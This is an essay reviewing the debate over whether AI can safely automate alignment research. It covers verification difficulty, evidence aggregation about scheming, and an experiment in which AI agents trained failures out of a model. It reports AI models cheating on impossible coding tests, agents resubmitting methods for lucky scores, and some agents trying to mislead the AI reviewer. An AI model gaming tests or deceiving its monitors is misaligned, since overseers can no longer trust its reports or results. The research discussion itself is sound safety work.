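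The client in such a case doesn't know anything went wrong, so trying again won't help. Hiring an expert to judge the work doesn't solve the problem either, because the client needs some expertise to tell an expert from a confident fraud. Wentworth recommends that people who want to use AI for alignment learn more about alignment themselves, and he thinks even partial knowledge would improve their chances.

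In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the argument to ordinary shopping. He says that if he researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find it bad in ways that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For example, if he sits at a desk with the screen at an awkward angle, his neck gets sore only much later, and then it takes some thought to work out why. He expects alignment research by AI to have the same kind of hidden faults.

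In the comments, he adds that people can't safely leave a system's alignment to AI if their survival depends on the system having even one property that is hard to check. His candidates include whether the system deceives people strategically, whether it builds another AI, and whether its idea of "human" or "dead" carries over to new situations as ours does. If safety requires twenty properties, and people can check nineteen perfectly but can only guess about the last, they can still only guess whether the system is safe.

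### Easier is not the same as easy

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied under the same post that Wentworth had attacked a different claim. Shah and Christiano hold that checking is *easier than producing*, while the post argues that checking isn't *easy*. A refrigerator with hidden faults is an argument against their claim only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than finding the faults. As another reader put it, he can tell that his pepper grinder grinds pepper but couldn't make one. (The claim that writing a program that halts is easier than checking one belongs to this dispute too.)

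Shah seems right about what he and Christiano claim, but the decision to rely on AI for safety depends on Wentworth's claim as well as theirs. In the cost formulas from earlier, "easier" means that checking costs less than doing the work, so *v* is smaller than *h*. Wentworth is worried about *m*, the share of wrong answers that the check misses, when the loss *L* is enormous. A quick check that misses one wrong answer in ten is excellent for plotting charts but useless for deciding whether to release a system that could escape human control.

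A high miss rate is also a problem when people do the research. Steven Byrnes, replying to Wentworth, pointed out that if people are too incompetent to recognise a good idea, they can't solve alignment on their own either. Wentworth answered that the people who want to hand the problem to AI usually haven't studied it deeply, and that people can learn to check better. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, largely agreed about what to do. He thinks people should do alignment research now, partly so they can automate it better later. But he thinks that if today's researchers could succeed with a lot more time, they would probably succeed with many AIs of roughly human ability.

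Others objected that people often successfully hand over work they couldn't do themselves. Jonathan Paulson gave the example of Apple's chief executive, who couldn't design an iPhone alone. Wentworth thinks this mostly works when the product is fairly standard and other experts can spot bad work, as doctors can with other doctors even though placebos easily fool patients. The commenter DirectedEvolution argued that President Kennedy could have offered a prize for a moon landing without understanding rockets, because anyone could see whether the astronauts landed and came back. DirectedEvolution accepts that alignment has no equivalent way to check success. An AI might behave well in every test because it is safe, or because the tests missed the situation in which it is unsafe.

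Shah's case for using AI doesn't depend much on how hard checking is. Suppose you have AIs twice as smart as you and need to align the next ones, which will be four times as smart. If the current AIs aren't aligned, more research by people alone probably won't change much, but if they are, their help improves your chances. He assumes that AI progress continues whatever you do. If people could stop it, convincing but wrong research from unaligned AIs would do harm, because it could persuade people to continue.

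### Experiments, proofs and conceptual work

Carlsmith thinks the answer depends on the type of alignment research, because people evaluate work differently in different fields. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, people mainly check whether a score improved, as in much research on making AI more capable. In normal science, people run experiments, and they have a good record of evaluating the results. In conceptual research, people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, which Carlsmith considers a rather weak method.

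Much alignment research looks to him like normal science. An experiment might test whether a training method makes a model more honest, and other researchers can repeat it. Formal proof is another strong check, provided the theorem matches the real system. Other work is conceptual, such as deciding what honesty would mean for a system far more capable than people, or whether we can learn anything about such a system from today's experiments.

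He therefore suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to make the conceptual work easier to check. AIs could run huge numbers of experiments on how well AI critics help human judges, or on when good behaviour learned from easy tasks carries over to hard ones. Better evaluation methods would make it safer to hand over conceptual work. This only works if methods that succeed on experimental questions also work on conceptual ones, and to find out whether they do, people need some way to check the conceptual answers.

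Carlsmith also distinguishes *output-focused* from *process-focused* evaluation. To find out whether a textbook on string theory is accurate, you can check what it says, which is output-focused, or find out who wrote it and how, which is process-focused. Most people use both. When a colleague hands you a paper, you check the argument, but you also have good reason to think she tried to get it right. With an AI, you may lack that evidence about the process, so you have to check the output more strictly than if a person had written the same paper. Wentworth made much the same point when he said that people can trust their own way of reaching a proposal.

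Alignment researchers disagree about which existing research is good, so evaluating the output doesn't settle much even when humans produced it. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that evaluation problems also slow the automation of other research, which gives companies a strong reason to solve them. But a LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* replied that companies can ultimately measure progress on capabilities by revenue, while only fallible human judgement can measure alignment. Companies can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable. Carlsmith still thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, although he considers failure plausible.

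### Sound papers, wrong conclusion

People could draw the wrong conclusion from a set of papers even if critics had caught every flaw in each one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could happen even if no AI deliberately sabotages its research. Someone has to combine the evidence into one estimate of whether the next AI system is safe. In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that the system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

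Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose you start out thinking that the system is as likely to be scheming as not, and that each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would bring the odds down to 1 to 1,024, a chance of about 0.1%. Now suppose that after reading all ten you still see a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless and leave the chance at 50%. The overall chance that the system is scheming is then

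0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

or about fifty times as high.

An AI critic could point out the shared theory in one sentence. But somebody would then have to judge whether the theory has a 10% or a 1% chance of being wrong, and no test can confirm that judgement the way a test can confirm a bug. Bowkis and colleagues have the same doubt about methods that split a hard question into easier ones, such as Leike's levels. Some of the easier questions still need judgement, such as how much evidence an experiment on one model provides about another. Existing methods also assume that combining the answers afterwards is simple.

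They expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training an AI on reviewers' approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. In most fields, later results expose such mistakes, but in alignment the result that exposes them could be a disaster.

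Bowkis and colleagues make their case by argument rather than measurement, and they don't estimate how often such errors would occur. They cite some failures of current models. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. The researchers acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

### Ten failures with scores

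In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried automating research on problems that already had tests. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false beliefs), and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could see each other's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

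Three to five tests measured each failure. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

score = (result after training − result before) / (perfect result − result before).

For example, if a model gave honest answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the score would be 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.17, and a single zero makes the combined score zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on one test and neglecting the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

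The agents never saw the test questions, and one further test for each failure stayed hidden from them entirely. On all ten hidden tests, the model trained with the top-scoring method did better than the untrained one. The improvements mostly held up in longer conversations that another AI designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the failures didn't disappear, and in some runs on sycophancy the agents achieved only 23% to 29% of the possible improvement.

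For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each person had at most eight hours to come up with an idea and couldn't test or revise it. The agents' best method was also the highest scorer of roughly 150, some of which probably scored well by luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. The result still suggests that cheap search works well when a score can guide it, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

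Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their plans. None of the methods they reported came from detected cheating. The 2.4% leaves out any cheating that the monitor missed, and Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases.

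In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this particular audit, while Anthropic's own alignment training wasn't limited to these ten failures.

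All this supports Carlsmith's view that research with a clear score is a good candidate for automation. It is much weaker evidence about conceptual research, because people had already done the conceptual part by deciding which failures mattered and which tests measured them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have no target if a failure were so new that no test for it existed. A better score also doesn't show how a much more capable system would behave. When Kirgis and colleagues left more of these decisions to AI agents, human reviewers rejected both papers.

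A more direct test of the dispute would use AI work that experts can judge but other people can't judge unaided. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts judge such work with AI help and comparing their verdicts with the experts'. If the verdicts rarely differed, even when the AI that produced the work had tried to hide its errors, Leike's plan would look much stronger. The test would still need experts whose verdicts people can trust, and Leike points out that this limits the tasks it can cover.
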